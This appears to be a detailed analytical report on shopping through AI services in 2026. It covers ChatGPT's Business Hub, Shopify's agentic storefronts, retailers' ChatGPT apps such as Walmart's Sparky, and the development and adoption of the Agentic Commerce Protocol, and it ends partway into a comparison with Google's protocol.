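On November 10, 2026, OpenAI introduced Business Hub in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. The trial service lets a company claim its ChatGPT profile, manage its information and see how people engage with it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) reported that verified businesses can edit their catalogs, prices and availability. A shop can now correct an old price directly, which seems to deliver at least part of the self-service that OpenAI had promised stores on the waitlist.

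Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that companies can also see how often ChatGPT mentions them. Until now they have had to rely on firms such as Profound, which estimate this from prompts the firms enter themselves, whereas OpenAI can count mentions in real conversations. Frequent mentions don't necessarily lead to sales, though. A mattress company might be mentioned often because people ask ChatGPT about its recalls.

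Business Agents, a separate feature, let companies offer their own AI agents in ChatGPT to answer questions about their products and services. Barry Schwartz, who covers the search industry, showed one from the pet supplies retailer Chewy in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent* (2026), although he did not yet have access to the tool for building them. A cat owner could ask Chewy's agent which foods suit an older cat, and Chewy would have more control over the answer than it has over ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations.

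Business Hub and Business Agent were both free at launch, according to *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* (Kanchwala, 2026). Business Hub is available in the markets ChatGPT supports, but only eligible online stores and online service companies in the United States can have a Business Agent. OpenAI plans to add more regions and types of business but has not said when.

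## Shopify's agentic storefronts: from ChatGPT to the merchant's checkout

On March 24, 2026, Shopify connected its merchants' stores to the relaunched ChatGPT through agentic storefronts, a sales channel that shows a store's products in AI chats and sends buyers to the store's own checkout. The stores did not have to build anything to appear in ChatGPT. Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) reports that Shopify had announced the channel in December 2025, before OpenAI's retreat.

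Under the new arrangement, buyers would find products in ChatGPT but typically pay on the merchant's website, according to Modern Retail. Shopify's March 11 email to merchants made this sound like the old arrangement by saying that buyers could "complete purchases inside ChatGPT."

### One candle, two checkouts

Suppose a small shop sells a $28 scented candle. The owner enters a title, description and price in Shopify's software and uploads a photo. Shopify Catalog, the company's product database, then assigns the candle a standard category and sends its details to ChatGPT and other AI services.

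Catalog also adds information the owner never entered. Shopify's *How agentic commerce works* gives the example of a candle listed under "home decor" that Catalog identifies as a popular Mother's Day gift because of when people buy it. That could help the candle appear when someone asks ChatGPT for a present under $30 for their mother, though ChatGPT still selects which products to show.

On a phone, choosing the candle opens the shop's website in a browser window that slides up over the chat. Harley Finkelstein, Shopify's president, demonstrated this in a launch video described by Digital Commerce 360 (2026). On a computer, the site opens in a new tab. The shopper pays on the shop's website, and the order appears in the shop's Shopify account with ChatGPT marked as its source.

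On a computer, this is close to what ChatGPT offered in April 2025, when it first linked to stores. In *Shopify stores are now shoppable inside ChatGPT (again, LOL)* (2026), Shopifreaks preferred the term "agentic discovery" to "agentic commerce," but judged the arrangement better than Instant Checkout because it gave merchants more control.

The same candle order would have worked differently under Instant Checkout:

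| | Instant Checkout | Agentic storefront |
|---|---|---|
| Who shows the payment page | ChatGPT | The store |
| Who collects the address and card details | OpenAI | The store's checkout |
| Several products in one order | No | Yes |
| Discount codes | No | Yes, if the store accepts them |
| Subscriptions | No | Yes, if the store offers them |
| Payment methods | Those ChatGPT offered | Those the store offers |
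| Link between the sale and ChatGPT | ChatGPT sent the order | The buyer came from ChatGPT |

Finkelstein said bundles and Shop Pay, Shopify's one-click payment service, also carry over to the new arrangement. A buyer who already uses Shop Pay therefore loses little of the convenience that Instant Checkout promised, but someone new to it may have to type an address and card number on a phone.

The merchant can now see what visitors do before they buy. OpenAI still has the conversation, and it may also learn about the purchase, because Shopify can share order data with ChatGPT. Merchants can control that sharing.

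Merchants are now less certain which sales came from ChatGPT. With Instant Checkout, every order came through ChatGPT's own systems. Now a shop may not credit ChatGPT with a sale to someone who finds a product there and later visits the shop on their own, but it does credit ChatGPT when a regular customer clicks through and buys.

### How about 30 stores became "millions"

At most a few dozen Shopify merchants had been selling through Instant Checkout, which OpenAI opened to retailers one at a time. On March 24, OpenAI published a statement in which Mani Fazeli, a Shopify vice president, said that "millions of Shopify merchants are open for business in ChatGPT."

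Shopify enrolled all eligible stores in agentic storefronts by default, so merchants who had never heard of the channel were included unless they changed their settings. Shopify could turn it on for all of them at once because it already held their product data and ran their checkouts.

But the two numbers count different things. The 30 or so were stores that sold products in the chat, while the millions are stores whose products can appear there with a link, which was already possible for stores without Instant Checkout. Three weeks before the relaunch, Finkelstein had predicted that getting millions of merchants live would take a year or two. Shopify got there early largely because merchants no longer needed a checkout in ChatGPT to count as live.

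The number also doesn't show how many stores have sold anything or appeared in an answer. Profound's July tests found only 10,607 merchants, on Shopify or elsewhere, after the switch to feeds. Real shoppers must see more stores than that, but it is far below the millions enrolled. Most of the enrolled stores are also small. Digital Commerce 360 counted only 118 Shopify users among North America's 2,000 largest online retailers.

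Shopify warns merchants that AI services can reorder Catalog's search results using their own rules, according to *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts* (Purva, 2026). A product could therefore be first in Shopify's preview and absent from ChatGPT's answer. Since May, merchants have been able to see which queries their products rank for and get advice on improving their data (Shopify, *A new home for Agentic Storefronts in your admin*, 2026).

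### Who can join, and what merchants control

The rules depend on the AI service:

| Service | Eligible stores | Where the buyer can pay |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Stores in Catalog that sell to US buyers | The store's website |
| Microsoft Copilot | Stores in Catalog that sell to US buyers | Copilot or the store's website |
| Google's AI Mode and Gemini | Initially, selected US stores | Google's service or the store's website |
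| Meta's Muse | Stores that sell to US buyers and meet Shopify's other conditions | Muse or the store's website |

A wool shop in New Zealand can therefore appear in ChatGPT if it ships to the United States. Merchants can choose which services receive their data. They can also turn off payment inside Copilot, Google's services and Meta's AI agent Muse while keeping their products visible there. ChatGPT has no such setting because its users already pay on the store's website.

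Shopify's default setting, "Allow Shopify to manage for me", also covers AI services that Shopify adds later. *Shopify Now Enrolls Your Store In Every New AI Shopping Channel* (Manic, 2026) reported that when Shopify added Meta on September 8, the setting sent eligible stores' products to it on launch day. The setting also turns on payment inside the AI service where that is available.

Meta's checkout has some of the limits that Instant Checkout had. Purva reports that it does not support subscriptions, bundles or customizable products, and that Google Analytics and custom tracking tools do not work there. The candle shop's owner might be happy with ChatGPT because customers still see the whole store, and not realize that Meta's users can buy the candle without visiting the store.

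On September 28, Shopify began letting AI agents in a shopper's browser fill in its checkout, apply a discount code and place the order once the shopper agrees. Merchants had even less choice about this change. Shopify applied it to every store, and its documentation describes no way to turn it off, according to News Wire's *Shopify lets AI agents place orders, NZ stores switched on* (2026).

Brands that run their stores on other software can join through Shopify's Agentic plan. Shopifreaks reported that Shopify announced the plan in January 2026 with a waitlist and opened it to everyone alongside the ChatGPT launch. A brand adds some or all of its products to Catalog and keeps its existing store. To appear in Google's services, it must also link its Google Merchant Center account, according to The Paypers' *Shopify launches Agentic Storefronts across major AI platforms*.

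The plan has no monthly fee. Shopify charges its usual payment rates when a sale goes through its own checkout, as it can in Copilot. A ChatGPT sale goes through the brand's website and its existing payment processor, so Shopify apparently earns no payment fee on it. Those sales still give Shopify a larger Catalog, which makes it more useful to AI companies.

### What Shopify's growth figures measure

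Shopify has published large growth multiples for AI shopping, but no dollar figures. The multiples have different starting points:

| Period or date | What grew | Growth | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Traffic from AI services | 7 times | January 2025 |
| November 2025 | Orders from AI searches | 11 times | January 2025 |
| First quarter of 2026 | Traffic from AI services | 8 times | First quarter of 2025 |
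| First quarter of 2026 | Orders from AI searches | Nearly 13 times | First quarter of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Traffic from AI services | 2.6 times | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Orders from AI searches | 3.3 times | Third quarter of 2025 |
| November 27, 2026 | Sales through AI agents in the Shop app | About 3.3 times | A year earlier |
| November 27–30, 2026 | Orders through AI services | 6.6 times | The same period of 2025 |

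The 2025 figures come from an earnings call covered in PYMNTS's *Shopify President*. The Keyword repeated them at the ChatGPT launch in March, when they were over four months old. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) gives both the third-quarter figures and the Black Friday (November 27) figure. The Black Friday figure covers only Shopify's own shopping app, so it is poor evidence about ChatGPT. The figure for the whole weekend comes from Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026).

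Agentic storefronts in ChatGPT cannot explain the early growth in orders. Orders had already risen 11-fold by November 2025, when few if any Shopify stores were live in Instant Checkout. The storefronts were open for only the last eight days of the first quarter of 2026.

The fall from 13 times to 3.3 times doesn't mean that orders fell, because the later figure is a comparison with the third quarter of 2025, when there were many more AI orders than in the first. If orders reached 11 times their January 2025 level that autumn and then multiplied by 3.3, they were at roughly 36 times the January level a year later, though the periods don't line up exactly.

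Orders also grew faster than traffic. If both figures cover the same shoppers, the conversion rate of visitors from AI services rose by about 27% in the year to the third quarter (3.3 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.27). Some of that increase may be an artifact, because a purchase made inside Copilot can add an order without adding a visit to the store.

Shopify called the starting level of AI orders small but gave no figure (Rijo, 2026, *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*). Ehsan cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that agentic purchases make up 0.4% of online transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, which implies that the average agentic purchase is worth half as much as the average online transaction. If the 0.2% share held for Shopify's merchants, AI services would have accounted for about $240 million of the merchants' $119.1 billion in third-quarter sales.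 Bain may define these purchases differently from Shopify, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

The same estimate suggests that AI contributed little to sales growth over the holiday weekend. Shopify's merchants sold $18.1 billion worth of goods, up 24%, or about $3.5 billion. Nichols (2026), in *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales*, attributed the increase partly to AI. If AI orders were 0.2% of sales and their value grew 6.6-fold, they supplied about $31 million of the increase, or less than 1%. Even at 1% of sales, they would explain less than 5% of it.

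AI services seem good at bringing stores new customers. Over the holiday weekend, the share of first-time buyers was about twice as high among AI orders as among orders from other channels, though some of them might have found the store anyway.

Finkelstein also reported that 74% of AI purchases in the third quarter were outside Shopify's 100 largest product categories. Ehsan takes this as a sign that agents spread demand more widely. But this is hard to judge without the same percentage for ordinary purchases, which could also be high.

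### What merchants gain and what they depend on

The arrangement is good for a small shop because it can appear in several AI services without maintaining a separate product feed for each. On ChatGPT, it also avoids the old 4% fee and OpenAI's waitlist for direct feeds.

The merchant's visibility also depends more on one supplier, Shopify. Profound's estimates imply that by early September, Shopify supplied the data for about 23% of the products ChatGPT recommended in Profound's tests (35% of the 65% that came from feeds). Shopify sends the same data to Microsoft, Google and Meta. If Catalog wrongly labels a candle as unsuitable for a gift, the mistake could reduce the candle's sales on all these platforms, and the merchant might never notice.

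Splitting the work between two companies also makes problems harder to trace. If the shop's orders from ChatGPT suddenly stop, Shopify can check whether Catalog is sending the product, but OpenAI controls the ranking. OpenAI's support staff cannot manage a merchant's catalog, settings or order reports, according to the company's *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*.

Shopify's size can help merchants too. A candle shop has no bargaining power over OpenAI, but Shopify supplies products from millions of stores that AI companies would struggle to sign up individually. Ehsan reports that Amazon has blocked outside agents and that eBay and Kohl's restrict them. These limits make Shopify's stores more valuable to companies building shopping agents. Shopify could use that position to negotiate better deals for merchants, but it could also use it to charge them, which its terms allow.

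Merchants have kept the most independence in ChatGPT over payment. The shop runs its own checkout and can email customers who sign up. But on Meta's service, the agent can place an order without the buyer visiting the shop's website. Ehsan (2026), in *Shopify Merchants Could Get AI Orders Without Shoppers Visiting Their Websites*, argued that this could bring merchants a windfall or slowly weaken their power, depending on terms the companies had not disclosed.

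Shopify's role in ChatGPT now includes advertising. *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026) reports that since September, US merchants have been able to connect their stores and buy ChatGPT ads through Shopify.

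## Retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT

Shopify links ChatGPT shoppers to its merchants' websites. Several large retailers wanted more than a link, so they built their own ChatGPT apps. OpenAI had introduced apps in October 2025, and about 100 companies had one by mid-March 2026, according to PYMNTS.

### What an app is and how a shopper opens one

An app consists of a server and, optionally, a visual panel that appears in the conversation, according to *Accept a payment via ChatGPT*, a guide by the payment company Checkout.com. The server offers ChatGPT tools, which are functions it can call, such as one that searches a store's products. OpenAI's documentation now calls the whole package a "plugin."

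Suppose someone asks a grocer's app for flour. ChatGPT calls the grocer's search tool, the grocer's server finds three kinds in stock nearby, and the panel shows them with prices. The grocer decides which flour comes first and whether to put baking powder next to it. Under Instant Checkout, the merchant's systems also answered ChatGPT's calls, but ChatGPT controlled the display, so the merchant had no screen of its own where it could suggest baking powder or show loyalty points.

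Shoppers can open an app by naming it or picking it from ChatGPT's tools menu, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT App Store*. OpenAI (2025) gives an example for Instacart, the grocery delivery service: "Help me shop for apple pie ingredients on Instacart." ChatGPT can also suggest Instacart's app when someone mentions a recipe. OpenAI has experimented with basing such suggestions on what people seem to want and how they use ChatGPT.

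OpenAI is also testing a way for shoppers to reach these apps from ordinary product results. According to OpenAI's *Product checkout conversion spec*, a seller with an app can get an "Open" button there, which opens the app in the conversation instead of sending the shopper to a website. The shopper doesn't need to know beforehand that the app exists.

For example, ChatGPT might list headphones at $24.99. When the shopper taps "Open," ChatGPT passes the product's identifier and the quantity to the app, which looks up the current price in the retailer's catalog. If the price has risen to $27.99, the app can show the new price immediately. In early November 2026, only approved partners could use the button, and they had to supply a product feed.

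### Sparky takes over from ChatGPT

When someone taps a Walmart product in ChatGPT, the retailer's shopping assistant, Sparky, opens inside the conversation and handles the rest of the visit. Daniel Danker described this plan to investors on March 4, according to Walmart's transcript.

A shopper who put peanut butter and foil in a Walmart cart earlier in the week might find protein powder in ChatGPT. Once the shopper logs in to Walmart, the powder joins the other two products in one order. Sparky recognizes Walmart+ members and applies their lower fees. It might also suggest a shaker bottle. A shopper who stops before checking out can finish the order in Walmart's own app the next day. These features address most of Danker's complaints about Walmart's trial of Instant Checkout.

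The app went live on March 24 in web browsers, with phone versions to follow. The Paypers reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers got it first and that free users would probably get it later in the spring.

Danker argued that an app is also better than a link, which sends the shopper to a different site that may begin by asking about cookies. That is a fair complaint, but in Walmart's own trial, shoppers who had to click through to its website bought more often than those who could pay in the chat. Since a link also needs no app, Sparky has to sell more than a link would to justify its cost.

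Shoppers also get less neutral results once Sparky opens. Danker said Walmart's advertising business would carry over, so a shopper can move from results that OpenAI says are not ads to a panel where suppliers may be paying for a better position, without leaving the conversation. Sparky also sells only what Walmart's stores and marketplace offer. Shoppers who want to know whether Target sells the powder for less can ask ChatGPT before opening Sparky.

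EMARKETER's *Walmart launches ChatGPT app, powered by Sparky* warned that the assistant was not yet fully reliable, so Walmart could lose some of the new customers ChatGPT was bringing.

### The 70% conversion figure

In an early pilot of Sparky in ChatGPT, users reportedly converted at about 70% of the rate of people using Walmart.com directly. This figure is unconfirmed. Forrester took it from The Tech Buzz, which attributed it to Walmart, but Danker did not mention it to investors on March 4, and OpenAI did not include it in the launch announcement.

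The pilot's figure has a different baseline from Instant Checkout's "three times lower," so the two aren't directly comparable, even though the pilot's looks much better. Instant Checkout's conversion rate was one-third of the rate for ChatGPT users who had to click through to Walmart's website, while the pilot's was 70% of the rate for people who used the website directly.

Suppose 3% of direct visitors buy something, so Sparky's rate is 2.1%. The result then depends on how often people who click through from ChatGPT buy:

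| Conversion rate of people who click through | Instant Checkout's rate | Sparky's rate | Sparky compared with Instant Checkout | Sparky compared with a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 2.1% | About twice as high | Worse |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.1% | About four times as high | Better |

Sparky is a big improvement on Instant Checkout in both cases, but it beats a link only in the second. Walmart has not published the rate for people who click through, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

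Drecksler (2026), in *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT*, put the conversion rate of Instant Checkout's "Buy" button at under 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. He did not name a source or specify which shoppers the rate counted, so the figure can't show which row of the table is more accurate.

The pilot's users may also have been unusually willing to buy. Someone who links a Walmart account is probably already a regular customer. If the pilot's results included only people who had opened Sparky, they left out everyone who saw a Walmart product in ChatGPT and ignored it.

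Later results are vague about ChatGPT. In June, Danker said that conversion had risen but gave no numbers. In November, Walmart said that using Sparky had led to a 40% increase in basket size (Best, 2026, *AI shopping agent drives 40% larger baskets, Walmart reveals*). But Sparky also runs on Walmart's website and in its app, so much of the increase may have come from there. Sparky may not have caused all of it either, since someone planning a week of dinners is more likely both to ask an assistant for help and to place a large order.

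### Where the customer pays

Reports from the spring of 2026 disagreed on whether apps could take payment. Forrester wrote in a single article both that apps technically supported payments and that they did not.

OpenAI's *Checkout API reference* shows that apps can take payment inside the chat. But in early November 2026, OpenAI still recommended sending shoppers to the retailer's own website or app to pay, and it described only this method as generally available.

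An app can also charge a card the customer has already saved with the retailer. The customer chooses the card and confirms the purchase without leaving ChatGPT. To collect a new card number, the app must use OpenAI's payment sheet, a panel that ChatGPT opens for the app. OpenAI offers the sheet only to select marketplaces, and not every user has access to it.

OpenAI's example is a $30 backpack that costs $38.50 with shipping and tax. The app sends ChatGPT the complete order, ChatGPT opens the payment sheet, and the shopper chooses a card and pays. The retailer then charges the card using a payment token, as in Instant Checkout, so OpenAI kept much of the payment technology when it withdrew that feature. Unlike in Instant Checkout, the retailer designs the cart, which can hold several products.

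Reports from March 2026 differ on whether customers could pay inside Instacart's ChatGPT app. OpenAI had presented it in December 2025 as the first app with a checkout inside ChatGPT, and PYMNTS reported in March that it was still the only one. But on March 27, Modern Retail reported that the app linked to Instacart's website for payment, and an Instacart spokesperson said the company did not see AI services as the place for the transaction itself.

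Instacart most likely took payment in the chat at first and had stopped by late March. Its checkout used Instant Checkout, which OpenAI was withdrawing that month. Alternatively, only some users may have had the in-chat option. OpenAI does not name the marketplaces now testing its payment sheet, so Instacart could be among them.

Most of the other companies kept payment outside the chat in March 2026:

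| Company | What it offered in ChatGPT | Where the customer paid |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Sparky, with a shared cart and loyalty | Walmart's payment system, apparently inside ChatGPT |
| Instacart | A grocery cart built from a recipe or request | Inside ChatGPT at launch, later on Instacart's website |
| Sephora | Beauty advice and loyalty rewards | Outside the chat, with in-app checkout planned |
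| DoorDash | A shopping list based on a recipe | Through DoorDash |
| Lowe's | Product details and availability | Lowe's website |
| Expedia | Help with planning a trip | Through Expedia |
| Etsy | Product results, with an app in development | Etsy's website |

It is unclear where ChatGPT users pay for Walmart purchases. Axios listed Walmart among retailers whose customers pay on the retailer's own site, but OpenAI's announcement described an app inside ChatGPT that supported Walmart payments.

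If Walmart's ChatGPT app relies on saved cards, it works best for existing customers, because new customers would first have to save a card on Walmart's website or in its standalone app. That would be a drawback, since Danker values ChatGPT partly for the new customers it brings.

Expedia has less choice than the stores because OpenAI currently approves apps only for purchases of physical goods, which would rule out payment for a hotel room.

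### Why retailers want control

Marshal Cohen, chief retail adviser at the research firm Circana, explained the retailers' position to Modern Retail by asking, "Why would I want to give someone else control of my customer base?" He feared that a retailer selling through someone else's checkout would be reduced to replenishing goods. If a shopper buys batteries through a "Buy" button in ChatGPT, the store ships them and has little to compete on except price, whereas in its own app it can also suggest a flashlight.

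The store also learns more about the customer through an app. Under Instant Checkout, it received the details of a single order, whereas with an app it can see which products the shopper looked at and rejected. Once a shopper logs in, Walmart can also draw on earlier purchases, including those made in its physical stores.

These are good reasons for retailers, but they don't prove that shoppers are better off. Groceries are the clearest case where both sides gain. If a store runs out of whole milk, Instacart can consider the customer's preferences when choosing a substitute, and it can track prices and stock for 30 products at once, which Instant Checkout was not built to do. Expedia's argument that travelers prefer to book with a brand they trust is also plausible, since a canceled flight causes more trouble than a late parcel, but Expedia benefits if people believe it.

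Some retailers thought they could keep enough control without building an app. On the day Walmart's app opened, Gap said it was making its products available to buy directly in Google's Gemini. According to Forrester, Gap's chief technology officer told CNBC that Google's protocol gave merchants more control over the shopping experience than OpenAI's did.

### The cost of an app, and how many people use one

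Drecksler observed that apps moved much of the development work from OpenAI to the retailers. A retailer has to build the server and usually the panel, connect them to its accounts and stock records, and update them when OpenAI changes its requirements. Lowe's can assign engineers to this, but a shop with five employees probably can't. Shopify declined to build an app because it had an easier way to send buyers to its merchants' checkouts. Etsy wanted an app that would highlight its sellers and their original items, but in March it had no specific timeline.

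PYMNTS reported that shoppers might not know retailers' apps existed or how to open them, and that they could simply follow a link to the store's website. Opening an app by name mostly helps people who already know the company, and someone who types "on Instacart" could just as easily open Instacart's own app. Suggestions and the "Open" button may help more, but they let OpenAI decide which retailer's app a shopper sees.

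The few published usage figures are modest. Instacart said in March that only a very small percentage of its orders came directly through AI agents, though it was encouraged by how people were using them. Lowe's declined to share sales figures, and its senior vice president Chandhu Nair said he did not expect an immediate lift in sales. Even in Walmart's own app, where Sparky is easy to find, people added the vast majority of items to their carts through the ordinary search box, Danker said.

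Walmart has since prepared for customers who shop through other companies' AI assistants. On October 21, 2026, it introduced Agent Profiles, the Walmart Agent Gateway and new terms for AI agents. In *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), Walmart described these as a way to give customers more transparency, security and control.

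## The Agentic Commerce Protocol after Instant Checkout

OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout but kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the published set of rules for messages between AI systems and merchants. Other products can still use those rules without Instant Checkout, much as people can still exchange email after one company discontinues its email program.

OpenAI and Stripe released ACP under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use and adapt it for free. A store that had built support for ChatGPT's checkout calls could therefore answer the same calls from another company's chatbot, but only if that company adopted the protocol and accepted the store.

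### Five versions in seven months

Each version of ACP has a date for a name and contains the complete rules. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's public repository lists five:

| Version | Main additions | Instant Checkout at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Checkout and delegated payment | Launching |
| December 12, 2025 | Improvements to fulfillment (shipping and delivery) | Live |
| January 16, 2026 | Capability negotiation | Live |
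| January 30, 2026 | Extensions, discounts and payment handlers | Live |
| April 17, 2026 | Carts, product feeds, orders, authentication and a link to the Model Context Protocol | Withdrawn |

The April 2026 version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol appears to be the latest, since Stripe's page for the protocol still linked to it in early December. OpenAI and Stripe had published five versions in under seven months, but no new one in the more than seven months after that. In September, the retail software company Fynd (2026) noted that the official repository still labeled the protocol a beta.

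The January versions made ACP more flexible. Capability negotiation lets an agent and a merchant work out which features they both support. Extensions are optional, so one store can support discount codes without requiring other stores to do so. Payment handlers describe the ways a merchant can take payment, and the merchant lists the available ones when it returns the order, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026).

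The protocol gained support for discounts five weeks before news of OpenAI's retreat broke. Shoppers still could not enter a discount code in Instant Checkout, so by February the obstacle was OpenAI's implementation in ChatGPT rather than the protocol.

OpenAI and Stripe published the protocol's cart on April 17, too late for Instant Checkout. News of the retreat had broken six weeks earlier, and the relaunch was more than three weeks old. SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a software kit from a payment company, describes it as a cart that the seller keeps before checkout begins. A Walmart customer could add peanut butter to it on Monday and foil on Wednesday.

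Even the first version of ACP allowed several products in one order, so the late date doesn't explain why ChatGPT sold one item at a time. That version lacked a way to keep a cart open between visits, the feature Walmart's Daniel Danker cared about most.

The authentication part also addresses old complaints. SumUp's kit uses it for 3-D Secure, an extra bank verification step that Worldpay's first version of delegated payment did not support. Stripe's page describes a broader use, in which a shopper authorizes an agent to act for them with a particular business through OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting account access. This could help a store recognize a loyalty member.

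The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI models to outside tools such as calendars and databases. The April version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) added a link to MCP, so an AI system that already uses MCP can reach a merchant's checkout the same way. *10 things we learned building for the first generation of agentic commerce*, by Stripe's Sadanani, had already listed MCP and buyer authentication among ACP's new features in March, so the April version may have formalized work already under way.

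Companies have been slow to adopt the newer versions. In July, OpenAI's checkout documentation still described MCP support as a future feature. Adyen's *AI agent API integration with ACP* accepts discount codes and lets shoppers agree to marketing emails, neither of which Instant Checkout offered. But in November 2026, Adyen's instructions for getting a payment token still required the September 2025 version.

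### What a product feed contains

OpenAI required merchants in Instant Checkout to supply a product feed, but the first version of the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) covered only checkout and delegated payment, according to its *Changelog* (2025). OpenAI added feeds to ACP with the March relaunch, but they did not appear in the published specification until April.

The entry below describes the black version of the $40 desk lamp from the background section. It uses the field names in OpenAI's *Product feed schema*, with an invented shop and a sale price.

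```json
{
  "item_id": "LAMP-BLACK",
  "group_id": "LAMP",
  "listing_has_variations": true,
  "variant_dict": { "color": "Black" },
  "title": "Desk lamp, black",
  "description": "Metal desk lamp with an adjustable arm.",
  "url": "(link to the black lamp's page)",
  "image_url": "(link to a photo of the black lamp)",
  "brand": "Northside",
  "seller_name": "Northside Lamps",
  "price": "40.00 USD",
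  "sale_price": "34.00 USD",
  "availability": "in_stock",
  "target_countries": ["US"],
  "store_country": "US",
  "is_eligible_search": true,
  "is_ads_eligible": false,
  "is_eligible_checkout": false
}
```

The brass lamp's entry would have the same `group_id`, which marks the two as versions of one product. OpenAI requires 11 of these fields, including the price and availability. It rejects an entry that leaves availability blank, but a shop that doesn't know its stock can enter "unknown."

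The last three lines control where the lamp can appear. Products are eligible for ChatGPT's search results unless the merchant opts out, but ads normally require the merchant to opt in. Changing the checkout line to "true" has no effect until OpenAI enables a separate checkout connection for the merchant. The format therefore still includes a setting for Instant Checkout's main function, but most merchants can't use it.

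The shop has to keep the entry up to date. It can't schedule the $34 sale to end on Sunday night, so it has to send the regular price again when the sale is over. Deleting the lamp from the feed doesn't remove it from ChatGPT immediately. According to OpenAI's *Overview* of file uploads, the company keeps a missing product for up to 14 days in case part of the feed was delayed. To remove the lamp sooner, the shop has to keep the entry in the feed and set `is_eligible_search` to "false."

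OpenAI has also kept changing the product feed format. Lengow's *Major Updates to the ChatGPT (OpenAI) Product Feed Specification* (2026), a July 27 notice to users of its feed software, reports that OpenAI had renamed some fields, removed others and added new ones. OpenAI still accepts many of the old names, so merchants have less to update.

A feed prepared for ChatGPT may not suit another AI service. Sadanani wrote that Stripe had seen brands reformat the same catalog in six ways to appear across several agents. Stripe sells a service that does this reformatting, so it has a reason to stress the problem. Sadanani also wrote before the April version of ACP, which at least gave the protocol a common feed specification.

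### Which parts have users

ChatGPT shoppers mostly benefit from the feed part of ACP today. The checkout part has other large consumer products behind it, while several of the April additions have none that is publicly known:

| Part of ACP | Large consumer products that use it |
|---|---|
| Product feeds and promotions | ChatGPT's shopping results |
| Checkout and payment | Microsoft Copilot, Facebook's "Buy now" ads and a few approved partners in ChatGPT |
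| Carts kept before checkout | None known |
| Delegated authentication | None known |
| Link to MCP | None known |
| Discovery file | None known |

Microsoft and Stripe announced Copilot Checkout on January 8, 2026, which lets shoppers buy from selected merchants inside Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to Forrester, Stripe supplies the merchants' data through ACP and processes payments with its Shared Payment Token, which Instant Checkout also used. Microsoft also worked with PayPal and Shopify on Copilot Checkout, so some orders may not use ACP.

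Facebook uses the protocol without a chatbot. A shopper who sees an ad for a team jersey can tap "Buy now" and pay inside the app with a card saved in Meta's wallet. Stripe said that this checkout is built on the protocol and named the sports retailer Fanatics and the clothing and home goods brand Quince among the sellers. Merchants can turn on the checkout in their Stripe accounts, and Meta may later extend it to Instagram.

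Facebook could give ACP's checkout a huge audience, but purchases there aren't good evidence of demand for shopping through AI, because the product comes from an ad and the buyer only has to pay. Stripe's announcement included no sales figures.

### Who governs ACP

OpenAI and Stripe govern the protocol as its "Founding Maintainers." They make decisions by consensus and have a procedure for disputes. They have suggested that a neutral foundation could take over as more companies join, but have not set a date.

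Sources differ on Meta's role. Stripe's documentation now credits Stripe, OpenAI and Meta with creating ACP. *ACP*, a guide by the payments company xpay, also listed Meta as a founding maintainer in May 2026. But the copy of the repository's introduction from that month named only OpenAI and Stripe, as did the protocol's website in August.

Meta most likely joined after the launch. Sadanani wrote in March that Stripe had developed the protocol with OpenAI, but did not mention Meta. Stripe's newer wording may describe the current maintainers rather than those who wrote the first version. Meta's use of ACP on Facebook makes its involvement believable either way.

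Several other companies have built support for ACP or promised it. Two weeks after the launch, Salesforce (2025) announced an Instant Checkout connection for thousands of merchants. Checkout.com announced its support in November in *Checkout adopts ACP, backed by OpenAI, to power agentic commerce* (2025). Adyen went further by publishing working instructions for AI companies. An agent sends its order to Adyen, which checks the merchant's stock, tax and shipping, so the AI company doesn't have to connect to each merchant.

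Support from payment companies is weak evidence of how many people shop this way. These companies earn money from whichever checkout people use, so they have good reason to support every protocol that might succeed. Forrester describes their strategy as being "connectors."

### Little sign of open use

According to ACP's website, any agent can call a compatible store's checkout, but the agent first has to find out that the store is compatible. Since April, stores have been able to show this by publishing a small discovery file at a fixed address on their websites.

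On October 5, 2026, Lumar, a company that scans websites to see whether they are ready for AI agents, looked for these files and found no merchant or platform publishing one. Lumar's *ACP* describes the protocol's adoption as "early pilots" and receding.

Lumar has a commercial interest in getting companies to think about AI agents, but it had little to gain from this result, which gives merchants no reason to pay for an ACP scan. The bigger limitation is that the file is optional and still only a proposal. ChatGPT, Copilot and Facebook don't need it to find merchants that already have arrangements with them or with Stripe. The result suggests that almost nobody is using ACP to let unfamiliar agents buy from unfamiliar stores, but it doesn't cover purchases made through those private arrangements.

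Other signs point the same way. In August, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's website listed discovery tools as "in progress" and directed AI companies to email Stripe. It still invited merchants to apply for Instant Checkout, five months after the retreat. SumUp's kit is written in Go, and Go's public package directory showed no other package using the kit, although the directory doesn't cover companies' private software.

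### How Google's protocol differs

Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) addresses the same basic problem as ACP. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of 50 AI services and 50 retailers, which would need 2,500 separate connections. With a shared protocol, each of the 100 companies would build its side only once.

| | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
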